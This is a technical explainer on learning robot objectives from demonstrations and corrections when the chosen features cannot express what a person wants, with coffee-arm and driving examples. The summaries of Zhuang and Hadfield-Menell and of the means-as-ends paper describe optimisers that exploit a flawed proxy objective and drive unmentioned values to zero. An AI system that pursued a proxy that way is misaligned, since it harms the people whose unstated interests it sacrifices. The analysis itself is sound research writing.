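# Can the chosen features represent what a person wants? Learning objectives from demonstrations and corrections

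## What does it mean for features to represent what a person wants?

Reward learning is a branch of robotics and machine learning in which a machine infers its goal from what people do, instead of following one that an engineer wrote. One central form, inverse reinforcement learning, infers the objective behind someone's behaviour. The objective can be a cost, which the robot tries to minimise, or a reward, which is a cost with the sign reversed. Control engineers call closely related methods inverse optimal control. Most of these methods assume that the designer has already chosen the right features, the quantities from which the objective is built.

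A robot arm has to carry a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table. A laptop is on the table, and its owner sits beside it. The arm could swing straight across the keyboard, move low over the tabletop, or go around the laptop and pass close to the owner's face. Each path from shelf to table is a trajectory, written x, and the robot needs a score for each before it can choose.

The score comes from features. A feature is a number that the robot computes from a single state or from a whole trajectory. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, gave an arm in this situation three of them. The first adds up squared velocities and so penalises inefficient motion. The second adds up the cup's distance from the table. The third stays at zero until the cup comes within a fixed radius of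 the laptop, then grows as the cup gets closer. Together they form a list Φ(x), and the feature weights θ set how much each entry counts:

C(x) = θ·Φ(x) = θ₁Φ₁(x) + θ₂Φ₂(x) + θ₃Φ₃(x)

Suppose a short path over the laptop has feature values (2, 5, 1) and a detour has (4, 6, 0). With weights (0.6, 0, 0.8), the short path has a cost of 2.0 and the detour 2.4, so the robot carries the coffee over the laptop. With weights (0.28, 0, 0.96), the costs are 1.52 and 1.12, so the robot takes the detour.

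The robot's hypothesis space is the set of all weightings it can consider. An intent is representable if at least one of these weightings expresses it, and the hypothesis space is misspecified if none does. The three features above include nothing about the owner's body, so no choice of three weights can make distance from the owner's face part of the arm's objective.

### Evidence about the weights

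The robot does not know θ and has to infer it from the person. In a demonstration, the owner guides the arm by hand through the whole task, from shelf to table, while its motors only offset gravity. A correction is a brief intervention, typically a push, while the robot is already acting. Engineers long treated pushes as disturbances for the robot to resist or wait out. In *Physical Interaction as Communication*, Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) treated them as observations of the person's objective, reasoning that people usually push a robot because it is doing the task wrong.

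A push lasts a moment, while the cost applies to a whole trajectory, so the robot has to translate one into the other. It bends its planned path in the direction of the push and takes the bent path as the one the person would prefer. The usual learning rule, which Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, set out before generalising it, is

new θ = old θ − α(Φ(bent path) − Φ(planned path)),

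where α is a step size. If the push lowers the summed distance to the table from 10 to 8 and leaves the other features alone, the table weight rises by 2α, and the arm replans to stay lower.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) treats both demonstrations and corrections as choices from a set of options, where the person's choice carries information about the reward. For a demonstration, the set contains every possible trajectory. For a correction, it contains every push the person could have made, each standing for the path it would produce.

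People do not pick perfectly, of course. Hands wobble, and an arm with seven joints is awkward to steer. The standard remedy is the noisily rational model, which assumes that people choose low-cost behaviour more often, but not always:

P(x) is proportional to exp(−β θ·Φ(x))

The probability of choosing an option is this expression divided by its sum over all the options. With two trajectories, of cost 1 and cost 2, the person picks the lower-cost one with probability 1/(1 + exp(−β)). That probability is 0.50 at β = 0, 0.73 at β = 1, and 0.99 at β = 5, so β measures how closely choices follow the cost. Since only the product of β and θ enters the formula, doubling every weight and halving β leaves the probabilities unchanged, which is why Bobu and colleagues fixed θ to have length one.

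### Three strengths of "represent"

In the strictest sense, features represent what a person wants if some weighting of them reproduces the person's own cost function. In a looser sense, the weighting only has to rank all trajectories as the person does. In the loosest sense, it only has to pick the same best trajectory as the person in the situations that matter. Features that meet a stricter standard also meet the looser ones, but the reverse isn't always true.

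An example with two owners and a robot whose only feature is path length shows how they differ. Ana's dislike of a trip grows faster than its length, so her cost is the length squared. Ben's cost is the length, plus 3 if the cup passes his face.

| Path | Robot's cost (length) | Ana's cost | Ben's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight across | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Past the chair | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Behind the laptop | 3 | 9 | 3 |

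The robot's cost function ranks the paths as Ana does but gives them the wrong costs. This is harmless as long as the robot knows how each path will turn out. But suppose the straight path has an even chance of being blocked, in which case the arm must go behind the laptop. The robot is then indifferent between trying the straight path and going past the chair, because it gives both an average cost of 2. Ana would rather it went past the chair, which has a cost of 4 for her, while trying the straight path averages 5. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) makes the general point that a ranking of trajectories alone does not contain enough information to choose well when outcomes are uncertain.

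For Ben, even the ranking is wrong, whatever weight the robot puts on length. The robot still does what he wants whenever the straight path is free. But if a vase blocks that path, it carries the coffee past his face, at a true cost of 5, when a path with a cost of 3 is available. A designer who tested only the clear table would have concluded that length was enough. Most users care about the loosest reading, which requires only that the robot choose the right path, but whether the features meet that requirement can be judged only for the situations considered.

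Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, argue that identifying the best behaviour is not enough to specify a task. In their example, a small grid has a goal square and a fire square. "Reach the goal quickly" does not distinguish an agent that walks into the fire from one that never leaves the start, though most people would consider one worse than the other. The paper therefore also defines tasks as orderings of trajectories or of policies (rules that pick an action in each state). A Markov reward scores each step without regard to what came earlier, and the paper proves that each kind of task includes cases that no such reward can express.

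*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives an example of a task that a reward scoring each step separately cannot capture. The task is "always go in the same direction", whether left or right. If always going left and always going right are both optimal, then at every point either move is optimal, and so is any mixture of the two. The reward therefore cannot rule out switching back and forth. Robot features are often sums of step-by-step scores, so they have the same limit, however many the designer adds. A feature that looks at the whole trajectory, such as the number of reversals, does not.

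### No fit, too many fits, and clumsy people

Misspecification is one of three ways in which learning θ can go wrong, and the other two look similar from outside.

In a misspecified feature space, no weighting of the features expresses what the person wants. Suppose the owner pushes the robot's arm away from her body, but the robot has no feature for her body. In the 2018 paper's opening example, the push also happens to change the arm's distance to the table, which causes unintended learning. The learning rule above adjusts the table weight, and the arm moves lower, which she never asked for.

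Non-identifiability is the opposite problem, where several weightings fit the evidence equally well. If the laptop was in another room during every demonstration, the laptop feature was zero on every path the person could have taken, so any laptop weight fits. The feature is underspecified, and repeating the demonstrations will not help. Skalse and colleagues stress that two rewards can produce identical expert behaviour, in which case no number of demonstrations can separate them. For example, a second reward can be made from the first by subtracting an amount on entering each location and adding it back, suitably discounted, on leaving. These changes cancel along the way, so the best behaviour stays the same.

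This ambiguity is harmless when every surviving candidate leads to the same action, as is often the case. But conditions can change. If someone brings the laptop back, the arbitrary weight starts to determine where the robot puts the coffee. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey covering both economics and machine learning, Rawat and Rust (2026) likewise note that rewards that fit observed behaviour equally well can predict different behaviour once the consequences of actions change.

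Noise is the mildest of the three problems. The right weighting is in the space and the evidence could single it out, but the person acts on their preferences imperfectly. More data does help here. If people's mistakes follow the exponential formula, the noise also carries information. When someone chooses one path over another 73% of the time, their choices reveal the size of the gap between the paths, relative to β, whereas always choosing the same path would reveal only the order. This is why Skalse and colleagues find noisy comparisons less ambiguous than noiseless ones.

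Bobu and colleagues illustrated the difference between noise and misspecification by giving the three-feature arm three demonstrations. The first, generated by computer, kept the cup as close to the table as possible, and the robot's probability concentrated on the weighting for staying close to the table. In the second, a person guided the arm by hand toward the same goal but less exactly, and the robot found the same weighting with its probability more spread out. The third, also computer-generated and flawless, kept the cup away from the person's body. The robot had no feature for that distance, so the demonstration looked random to it, and its probability spread almost evenly over every weighting.

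In practice, the boundary between noise and missing features is less clear. Rawat and Rust explain how economists derive the same choice formula by assuming that people always choose what is best for them, but that the analyst can't see some of their reasons, so their choices look random. On this account, the "noise" consists of missing features. The derivation depends on the assumption that the hidden reasons are drawn independently for each choice. A wish for personal space instead influences every trial in the same direction, and a model that treats it as noise will lead to the wrong conclusion about the features it does have.

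A misspecified feature space can still produce a good fit. *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* (Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla, 2018) describes a row of five cells whose true reward rises from left to right, and a learner that can see only whether it is in the middle cell. Heading for the best end and heading for the worst end have the same feature totals for this learner, so it can match its teacher's totals perfectly and still end up at the worst end.

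### Why not use more features?

Designers have reasons not to give the robot a longer list of features, or to replace the list with a large neural network. One is identifiability. In a world with 100 states and 4 actions, a free reward for each state and action has 400 unknowns, while even a complete record of how often the person takes each action in each state supplies only 300 independent numbers. Three weights on known features are far easier to estimate. An unrestricted reward also fits too easily. Rawat and Rust point out that setting the reward to the logarithm of each action's observed probability reproduces the behaviour perfectly, whatever the person's real motives, so the fit cannot show whether the model has those motives wrong.

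The other reason is that data are scarce. Bobu (2023) notes in a doctoral thesis, *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans*, that methods which learn straight from raw observations can need hundreds or thousands of demonstrations per task. A kitchen robot may get only five. These methods also tend to learn spurious correlations. If the owner sat on the left in every demonstration, a flexible model may learn "keep right" when she meant "keep away from me". Very large reward models do work where data are plentiful, and Rawat and Rust cite a Google Maps system that fitted 360 million parameters to 110 million trips.

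So the short list of features is a sensible choice, but it makes misspecification more likely. In Bobu's view, no list could be complete anyway, because preferences vary between people, places and tasks. Even when everyone cares about the cup being "close", they disagree about what counts as close.

Keeping a probability distribution over θ instead of a single guess guards against picking the wrong candidate too early, but it cannot reveal that every candidate is wrong. Suppose two weightings start out equally likely, and the person's behaviour has probability 0.4 under the first and 0.02 under the second. Bayes' rule gives the first a probability of about 95%. If the behaviour instead matched both poorly, with probabilities 0.002 and 0.0001, the first would still get about 95%. Bayes' rule divides by the total over the candidates, which discards the information that neither explained the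 behaviour well. One way to keep that information is to have the robot estimate β along with θ.

In 2018, Bobu and colleagues wrote that existing methods assume one of their hypotheses is correct and use human input only as evidence about which one. In 2020, they restated the problem for both demonstrations and corrections, writing that the person's true cost may lie far from every cost the robot can express. They named semi-autonomous driving, aircraft control and household robots as settings where designers cannot foresee every requirement, but ran their experiments only on a robot arm.

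## What does a robot learn when its features cannot express the intent?

A robot can do a task nearly as well as an expert without finding the weights the expert gives to each feature. Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng built a learning method on this fact in 2004. Their learner looks for behaviour whose feature totals match the expert's on average, which limits how much worse than the expert it can do. The proof of this limit assumes that the features include everything the expert cares about, so the limit is not guaranteed if one is missing.

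### Matching the expert's totals

Write μ for the list of average feature totals that a way of behaving produces. If an expert's paths have an average length of 10 and an average closeness to the laptop of 0.5, then μ(expert) = (10, 0.5). Suppose the true cost of a path is θ*·Φ(x), where θ* holds the true weights and has length one. Since the cost is a weighted sum, its average is the same weighted sum of the average totals. The robot's extra cost over the expert is therefore

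θ*·μ(robot) − θ*·μ(expert) = θ*·(μ(robot) − μ(expert)) ≤ ‖θ*‖ × ‖μ(robot) − μ(expert)‖

The last step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality: multiplying two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding the results never gives more than the product of the lists' lengths. Because θ* has length one, if the robot's totals are within a distance ε of the expert's, its extra cost is at most ε. This holds for any θ* of length one, so the robot doesn't need to find θ*.

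Now suppose the true cost includes a feature that the robot lacks. The extra cost splits into two parts:

extra cost = θ_seen·(difference in seen totals) + θ_missing × (difference in missing total)

The robot can measure the seen totals and make the first part small, but it cannot check the second. Cauchy–Schwarz still holds, but the distance in it now includes a total that the robot never measured, so a perfect match on the other features no longer makes that distance small.

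### The laptop moves

A person wants a robot arm to minimize the sum of its path length and its closeness to her body. The robot has features for path length and closeness to a laptop, but none for closeness to her body. During training, the laptop is right in front of her, and the arm can take path A or path B. Later, someone moves the laptop to the far end of the table, and the arm can take path C or path D.

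| Path | Length | Laptop | Body | Her cost | Robot's cost (laptop weight 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (training) | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| B (training) | 8 | 3 | 3 | 11 | 11 |
| C (laptop moved) | 10 | 0 | 3 | 13 | 10 |
| D (laptop moved) | 10 | 3 | 0 | 10 | 13 |

She prefers A in training. With a length weight of 1 and a laptop weight of w, the robot gives A a cost of 10 and B a cost of 8 + 3w, so it can explain her preference only if w is above 2/3. A natural estimate is w = 1. If she is noisily rational with β = 1, she chooses A about 73% of the time, and only w = 1 predicts exactly that rate.

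At this weight, the robot's costs for A and B match hers, so the training data could not reveal a problem. After the laptop moves, the robot takes C, which passes her body and has a true cost of 13, instead of D, which has a true cost of 10. Any positive laptop weight leads to the same choice. More demonstrations in the original room would only have made the robot more confident in its estimate.

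### The closest wrong objective

A perfect fit like this one is a special case. Suppose instead the robot watches her choose equally often in both rooms. The laptop weight must be above 2/3 to explain her preference for A and below zero to explain her preference for D. No single weight can do both, but a standard learning algorithm will still return a weight.

Maximum likelihood returns the weighting that gives the observed choices the highest probability. As the data grow, the average log-probability per choice approaches

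−(entropy of her choices) − KL(her choices ‖ the model's predictions)

The entropy measures how variable her choices are and doesn't depend on the robot's weights. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the predicted probabilities equal the real ones and grows as they differ more. Maximising the likelihood therefore means minimising the divergence. Every objective the robot's features can express is wrong, and the robot learns the one that comes closest to predicting her choices, which may not be the one that would lead to the best behaviour.

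Under the noisily rational model, the slope of the log-likelihood in each free weight is proportional to the gap between the person's average total for the corresponding feature and the model's. This gap is zero at the best fit, so maximum likelihood also matches feature totals and has the same limitation.

In the two rooms, with β and the length weight both held at 1, the best-fitting laptop weight is about 0.14. The fitted model matches her average closeness to the laptop exactly, at 1.83. But it predicts that she will choose A 17% of the time and D 39% of the time, while she actually chooses A 73% of the time and D 95% of the time. A robot that minimises this cost takes B in the first room and C in the second. Both choices are wrong, although data from either room alone would have led to the right choice in that room.

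A Bayesian learner does no better, and more data can make it certain of the wrong objective. Under Bayes' rule, the log odds between two weightings grow on average by a fixed amount per observation, equal to the difference between their divergences. Between laptop weights of 0.14 and 1, that amount is about 1.24 for each pair of choices, one in each room. After ten pairs, the typical odds are more than 200,000 to 1 in favour of 0.14. This holds if her choices are independent and one candidate is strictly closer than the rest. If two candidates tie, the posterior may never settle between them.

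The same thing can happen with medical records. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe doctors who give Treatment A to the 25% of patients who have low blood pressure and Treatment B to everyone else. If the records omit blood pressure, ordinary inverse reinforcement learning may infer that B is better and that the doctors choose wrongly 25% of the time. A noisily rational model with β = 1 would fit those records perfectly by giving B an advantage of ln 3, or about 1.1. A system that acted on the result would give B to every patient.

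Benac and colleagues propose a way to measure how much information might be missing. Their method first fits the best reward it can to the recorded data and freezes it. It then gives each patient's history its own adjustment to the reward, keeping the adjustments as small as possible while making the doctors' actions look close to optimal. The researchers report that in their experiments these adjustments grew with the amount of missing information, and that leaving out unimportant features had little effect. The method relies on trusting the experts, and it can't recover the missing information itself. It would also miss the laptop problem if the person always chose A in training, because a laptop weight of 1 would already explain all her choices and no adjustment would be needed.

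### How much can a blind spot cost?

Haug and colleagues measure how badly the failed step in the guarantee can fail with a number called the teaching risk. They represent the learner's view of the true features as a matrix, which in the simplest case selects some of them. A change in the true features is invisible to the learner if the matrix maps it to zero. The teaching risk ρ is the largest change in true reward, up or down, that an invisible change of length one can cause. Equivalently, it is the length of the component of θ* in the invisible directions. It ranges from 0, when the learner can observe everything that affects the true reward, to 1, when it can observe none of it.

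In the laptop example the true weights on length, laptop and body are (1, 0, 1), which become (0.71, 0, 0.71) when scaled to length one. The robot cannot see the body feature, so ρ = 0.71. Their main theorem then repairs the guarantee:

extra cost < ε/σ + ρ × D

ε is the gap between the learner's feature totals and the expert's, as the learner sees them, and σ measures how far the learner's view shrinks the differences it can see (σ = 1 if it sees just some of the features). D is the greatest distance between the feature totals of any two ways of behaving. When ρ is zero, the bound reduces to the old guarantee, up to the factor σ. When ρ is large, the loss may be large even if the learner perfectly matches the totals it sees.

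The loss can be that large. If the training room also had a path E, with length 10, laptop closeness 0 and body closeness 3, the robot could not tell E from A. But E would be worse for the person by 3, or by 2.12 with the scaled weights. The two paths are 3 apart in the true features, and 0.71 × 3 is also 2.12.

The bound is usually pessimistic, though. Haug and colleagues tested it on a 20-by-20 grid with 100 true features, giving each learner a random view of between 1 and 100 dimensions. Learners with lower teaching risk performed more consistently, but many with fairly high risk also did well. High risk did less harm when distant rewards counted for more, because a learner could then do well enough by finding any good region.

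Two limits matter for robots in homes. First, calculating ρ requires the true weights, so a robot cannot use it, although a teacher who knows the weights can. Second, the theorem covers a single environment, in which the learner has demonstrations to match. The bound does not apply after the laptop moves, because the robot has no demonstrations from the new room.

A teacher who knows what the learner cannot see can sometimes reduce the damage by demonstrating suboptimal behaviour. In the five-cell row, where the learner sees only the middle cell, the best behaviour is to go back and forth between the two cells at the good end, but a learner shown this may copy it at the bad end. If the teacher instead goes back and forth between the middle cell and its better neighbour, the learner's worst mistake is to use the other neighbour, which does much less harm.

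Haug and colleagues also prove that when ρ is above zero, the truly best behaviour looks suboptimal to the learner under every weighting it has. Missing features would be easy to notice if this always held, but the proof assumes that the set of achievable feature totals has a smooth boundary. The result can fail when the choice is between a few separate paths, because the set then has corners. In the training room, for example, ρ is 0.71, yet A looks optimal to the robot.

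### Errors about the person

The discussion so far has assumed that the robot correctly models how people choose. That model may also be wrong, and results about such errors are easy to mistake for results about features. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) asked how far a person's real behaviour can depart from a learner's model of it before the learner infers the wrong reward. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) asked how large the error in the inferred reward can then be. Both papers assume that the true reward is one of the learner's candidates, so their theorems concern the model of the person and her world and do not cover missing features.

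| What is wrong | What happens to the inferred reward |
|---|---|
| The value of β in a noisily rational model | It still ranks all policies correctly |
| The choice rule, though the person can take any action and takes the best ones most often | A noisily rational learner still finds the best policies, but may rank the others wrongly |
| Anything at all, if the learner assumes perfect choices | No guarantee survives |
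| The discount rate, or the effects of actions | No guarantee survives, however small the mistake |
| The list of features | Outside the analysis |

The discount rate sets how much less a person cares about later outcomes than immediate ones, and economists' estimates of it vary widely. Skalse and Abate (2024) measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that the two rank all policies identically. They prove that if the learner's discount rate is even slightly off, no one can guarantee a learned reward closer than 0.5 to the person's actual reward, and two rewards that far apart are nearly unrelated. The same holds if the learner is slightly wrong about what actions do.

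They also show that tiny changes in observed behaviour can correspond to very different rewards. In one example, two people are almost indifferent between two paths. With β = 1, one chooses the left path 50.25% of the time and the other 49.75%. They behave almost identically but have opposite preferences, so a robot that knows only each person's ranking would take the left path for one and the right path for the other. Taking the wrong path would hardly matter to either person, so a large distance between rewards need not mean a large practical loss.

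These are worst-case results, and the most pessimistic ones rely on a very large set of candidate rewards. The theorem about tiny changes in behaviour, for instance, needs the set to contain every reward of a given size, and a robot with three features has a far smaller set. Skalse and Abate note that a restricted set may exclude the rewards that cause the trouble, but they point out in the 2024 paper that it is difficult to make sure the true reward stays in. A short feature list may thus protect a robot from errors about the person but expose it to errors about the features.

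Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, need only an upper limit on how far from optimal each demonstrator is, not a detailed model of human choice. They keep every reward consistent with all the limits. They construct cases where their method converges on the right rewards while a maximum-entropy method, which uses a noisily rational model, keeps a fixed error. But they too assume that the true rewards are among those consistent with the data.

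### Optimising an objective with something left out

A robot that learns the wrong objective then optimises it. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) studied how optimising an objective affects the things it omits. In their model, a person values several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but limited resources prevent them from all growing at once. The robot's objective includes only some of these attributes and increases with each one it includes.

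Their first theorem is that if the robot's optimisation settles on a final state, every unmentioned attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. If an unmentioned attribute were above its minimum, the robot could score higher by lowering it slightly and using the freed resources to raise a mentioned one, so the optimisation would not have settled.

They illustrate the model with a recommender system whose designer values ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being equally. The squares of the four can add up to at most 100. Suppose each starts at 4, for a total value of 16, and none can fall below zero. The system optimises only revenue and engagement. Spare resources let both rise to about 5.8, which brings the total to 19.7. After that, the system can increase them further only by reducing diversity and well-being. It ends with revenue and engagement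 at about 7.1, the other two at zero, and a total of 14.1. A designer who checked only the early results would have thought the objective was working well.

The second theorem gives conditions under which the outcome becomes arbitrarily bad. Changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. The first condition holds, for example, when each further gain in an attribute is worth less and less relative to the resources it uses. The robot must also optimise without limit and without anyone changing its objective. These conditions don't fit an arm carrying coffee, which finishes in seconds and can't get endlessly closer to a face. The first theorem is more relevant to the arm, since keeping clear of the person's body competes with taking a short path and keeping clear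 of the laptop.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also find two ways to avoid this problem. If the robot can hold fixed the attributes that the objective leaves out, a suitable objective on the others cannot mislead it, though this is hard to do without knowing what the missing attributes are. The person can instead keep updating the objective to include whatever she currently cares about most. This guarantees improvement if the robot moves slowly between updates and doesn't waste resources.

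Optimisation can also magnify a small error when the learned reward treats a means as an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) constructs a case where the goal has a large reward M, but reaching it commits the agent to a very long spell in an ordinary state. If the learned reward also gives M/20 to a state that is only a step towards the goal, the agent does best under that reward by staying there for good, since M/20 at every step beats M once in a very long while. The laptop weight is a similar mistake, because it treats something that went along with what the person wanted as if she wanted it for itself.

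### Does caution help?

A robot often cannot narrow its candidate rewards to one, so it could plan for the worst of them. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose choosing the action that minimizes the greatest possible loss over all rewards consistent with the evidence. The robot can also use that loss to judge whether its evidence is good enough for the task.

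In the laptop example, the robot's evidence is consistent with every laptop weight above 2/3. C is better than D for all of these weights, so the method chooses C and calculates a worst-case loss of zero. The actual loss is 3, and the guarantee fails because the true objective was not among the candidates.

Now suppose the robot also has a body feature, and the laptop weight a and the body weight b each lie between 0 and 1. The training evidence implies only that a + b is above 2/3. In the new room, choosing C could lose 3 (if a = 0 and b = 1), and so could choosing D (if a = 1 and b = 0). Even choosing between them by coin toss has a worst-case loss of 1.5. The robot still can't tell what the person wants, but it can now calculate its uncertainty, and it could ask the person.

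*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) gives each feature its own β, so that a robot can represent which features a person paid little attention to while demonstrating. The paper takes the list of candidate features as given, so it addresses underspecified features but not missing ones.

### When a missing feature does no harm

Sometimes the robot doesn't need the feature. The simplest case is when the feature has the same value on every available path, because it then adds the same amount to every path's cost and doesn't affect which path the robot chooses. For example, distance from a person's body is irrelevant if she is out of the room.

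A missing feature is also harmless if it always equals the same weighted sum of features the robot has. For example, while a laptop sits in front of its owner, paths close to the laptop are also close to the owner, so a weight on closeness to the laptop can replace a weight on closeness to the owner. The relationship has to hold for every path the robot will choose between, even after someone rearranges the table. Training data can support this only for the rooms they come from.

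Otherwise the outcome depends on how much the missing feature could matter. Suppose the robot has the right weights for the features it does have. On those features, the path it picks is at least as good as the path that is best overall, so its extra cost cannot exceed the difference between the two paths in the missing part of the cost. If closeness to the body never adds more than 3 to the cost, the robot's path costs at most 3 more than the best one. If that path also beats all the others by more than 3 on the robot's features, it is the best one overall.

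The condition that the weights be right is easy to overlook. In the moved-laptop example, the person doesn't care about the laptop, so the right weight for it is zero. The missing feature had already distorted that weight during training, though the distortion did no harm then.

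## How well do chosen features capture human driving?

Researchers can use public traffic recordings to fit feature weights to some drives and test whether those weights predict others. The features vary little between studies. *Probabilistic Prediction of Interactive Driving Behavior via Hierarchical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) uses the gap between the car's speed and the speed limit, the distance to the car in front, the smoothness of the ride, and whether the car is reaching its short-term goal, such as another lane. *MPCFormer* (2025), a planner with a hand-written cost function, has similar terms for position, speed, comfort and lane, and adds heading and smooth steering. The formulas are usually simple. In *Learning Human Rewards by Inferring Their Latent Intelligence Levels in Multi-Agent Games* (2021), the comfort feature is acceleration divided by its maximum, then squared,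 so half the maximum scores 0.25.

### What the usual list leaves out

These features describe the car's own trip and its risk of a crash. In *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018) called such an objective selfish. They argued that ignoring inconvenience to other people did little harm while cars only predicted what people would do and kept out of the way. Newer planners also predict how people will react to the car. Such a planner can predict that a driver will brake if the car cuts in, but its objective doesn't penalize making the driver brake.

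The researchers therefore added a feature for the inconvenience that the car causes:

courtesy cost = max(0, other driver's cost − other driver's cost in the best case)

If a driver would have a cost of 2 in the best case and the car's merge raises it to 5, the courtesy cost is 3. If the car lowers the driver's cost to 1, the courtesy cost is zero, so the car gets no reward for helping the driver. In simulated lane changes, a larger weight on courtesy made the car leave a bigger gap, and when the other driver was going fast enough, the car merged behind them instead.

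A designer who adds courtesy to the list must still define "the best case", and that choice can determine whether the car yields. Sun and colleagues tried three definitions: the car is absent, the car does everything it can to help, or the car carries on as before. In one simulation, a person wants to turn right into the path of a car coming from the left. Under either of the first two definitions, the car slows down and lets the person go. Under the third, the car goes first, because the person would have had to wait anyway and so the car causes no extra inconvenience.

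Sun and colleagues then tested the feature on 153 lane changes from NGSIM, a set of highway recordings. They used 100 of the lane changes to learn two cost functions, one with courtesy and one without, and compared the functions' predictions on the other 53. The version with courtesy predicted paths significantly closer to those the drivers took. This is good evidence that the shorter list lacked something, but weaker evidence that it lacked courtesy, because a driver who leaves a large gap may be considerate or may just not want to be hit from behind.

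People may also want to give more room to an erratic driver, or to be ahead of a nearby car rather than behind it. A feature that measures only the distance between two cars cannot represent either preference.

### Learning a fifth feature

People also differ in how they like to drive. An earlier study by Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues used a short list of features and found much the same objective for every participant. The participants may have wanted the same thing, or the features may have been too crude to capture their differences. Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021) investigated this in *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* by letting a neural network add a feature for each person.

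They used a simulator with a three-lane road and two cars. One car, standing in for a human driver, always moved from the right lane to the middle lane along the same path. Participants saw two possible paths for the other car and chose the one they preferred. The researchers began with four hand-written features, each of which is higher for better driving:

| Feature | Where it is highest |
|---|---|
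| Staying in lane | At the centre of any of the three lanes |
| Keeping speed | At the maximum speed |
| Heading | Pointing straight along the road |
| Collision avoidance | Far from the other car |

There was no separate feature for the edge of the road. The reward was a weighted sum of the four features, with no negative weights, and the probability of choosing a path followed the noisily rational model.

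Fifteen people with driving licences each answered 100 of these questions. For each question, the program looked for two different sets of weights that both fitted the person's answers so far, and showed the best path under each. The researchers chose this method because an established alternative, which picks the most informative question, could produce absurd ones. One such question offered a choice between a car that repeatedly crashed into the other car and one that left the road and reversed. Everyone then answered the same 75 further questions, which the researchers kept for testing.

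The network took in the car's sideways position, speed and heading, and its distance from the other car, and produced a single number that became the fifth feature. The researchers trained it on each person's first 70 answers, repeated the training 40 times, and used the next 30 answers to select the best five networks. On the 75 test questions, the fifth feature improved accuracy for 14 of the 15 people, by between 2% and 21%. If these are percentage points, the gains range from one or two questions to about sixteen. The exception was user 3, whose answers the four original features predicted best.

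For user 1, the learned feature was highest when the car pointed straight ahead and fell steeply on either side. The hand-written heading feature can't match this shape because it is the sine of the car's angle. It falls by only 0.13 when the car is 30 degrees off course and by 2 when the car faces backwards. At any weight, the penalty for facing backwards is about 15 times the penalty for being 30 degrees off.

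User 1's feature was also lower near the other car and outside the lanes, and it was highest just to the left of the other car. It could not distinguish being ahead from being behind because the network received only the distance between the cars. When the researchers added an input for whether the lengthwise gap was growing or shrinking, user 1's feature favoured being ahead. The extra input did not have the same effect for everyone. Most people's learned features combined speed, heading and collision avoidance in some form.

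The network therefore mostly relearned quantities that the list already covered, and much of the improvement probably came from better formulas for them. The original features were still misspecified, since no weighting of the four gives user 1's sharp peak in heading. But a network with these inputs could never learn that someone cares about a cyclist, because none of its inputs depend on one.

The test questions are limited in a similar way. Katz and colleagues generated them by drawing random weights for the four original features and finding good paths under those weights, so paths that make sense only because of some other consideration were unlikely to appear. The other car also behaved the same way every time, so the held-out answers cover new choices in a familiar situation.

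Katz and colleagues picked each person's best path from 10,000 candidates. With the original features, the paths were almost identical for everyone except user 13, who had chosen many paths that went backwards. With the learned feature, the paths varied from person to person, and all except user 3's stayed on the road and avoided a collision. User 3, who had the least to gain from a fifth feature, got a worse path with it.

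When a person chooses between two paths, the program picks both options and the person can't offer a third, so the choice is neither a demonstration nor a correction. Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, points out that comparisons are more reliable than demonstrations because people often demonstrate tasks badly, for instance when a robot is hard to operate remotely. But each comparison provides little information. The answer to a two-way question carries at most one bit, so the 70 training answers carried at most 70 bits.

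The chosen features also limit what can be learned from demonstrations and corrections, because these usually feed into the same kind of weighted sum. If no weighting can represent user 1's preferences about heading, this remains true whether user 1 expresses them by choosing, driving or grabbing the wheel. But a driver who wants to leave room for a cyclist can demonstrate this on the road, whereas a comparison can reveal it only if one of the two paths leaves room.

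### Comparing objectives on recorded drives

Naumann, Sun and colleagues examined the choice of cost function in *Analyzing the Suitability of Cost Functions for Explaining and Imitating Human Driving Behavior* (2020). Naumann says this line of work aims to find out how well a learned cost function can reproduce demonstrated highway driving.

The two verbs in the paper's title, explain and imitate, set different standards. A cost function explains a drive if the recorded path has a lower cost than the alternatives, or at least no higher. It imitates the drive if a planner minimising that cost would produce a similar path. A cost function that assigns zero to every path meets the weaker version of the first standard, but nothing in it would lead a planner to drive like a person. Comparing feature sets fairly therefore requires examining the paths they produce as well as the scores they give.

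Many comparisons vary something other than the features. *Conditional Predictive Behavior Planning with Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Human-like Autonomous Driving* (2022) compares weights tuned by a human expert with weights learned from data. The learned weights gave markedly more human-like plans, and two learning methods performed about equally well. This is a good reason to learn the weights, but even the best weights for a given set of features can describe what drivers want poorly.

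*Learning Human Rewards by Inferring Their Latent Intelligence Levels in Multi-Agent Games* keeps the features fixed and varies the model of how drivers reason about one another. With simulated drivers, the researchers could compare the learned reward with the one they had written. A real driver's true reward is unknown, so with real traffic they could measure only how probable the recorded drives were under the learned model and how closely the model's paths matched drives in a test set.

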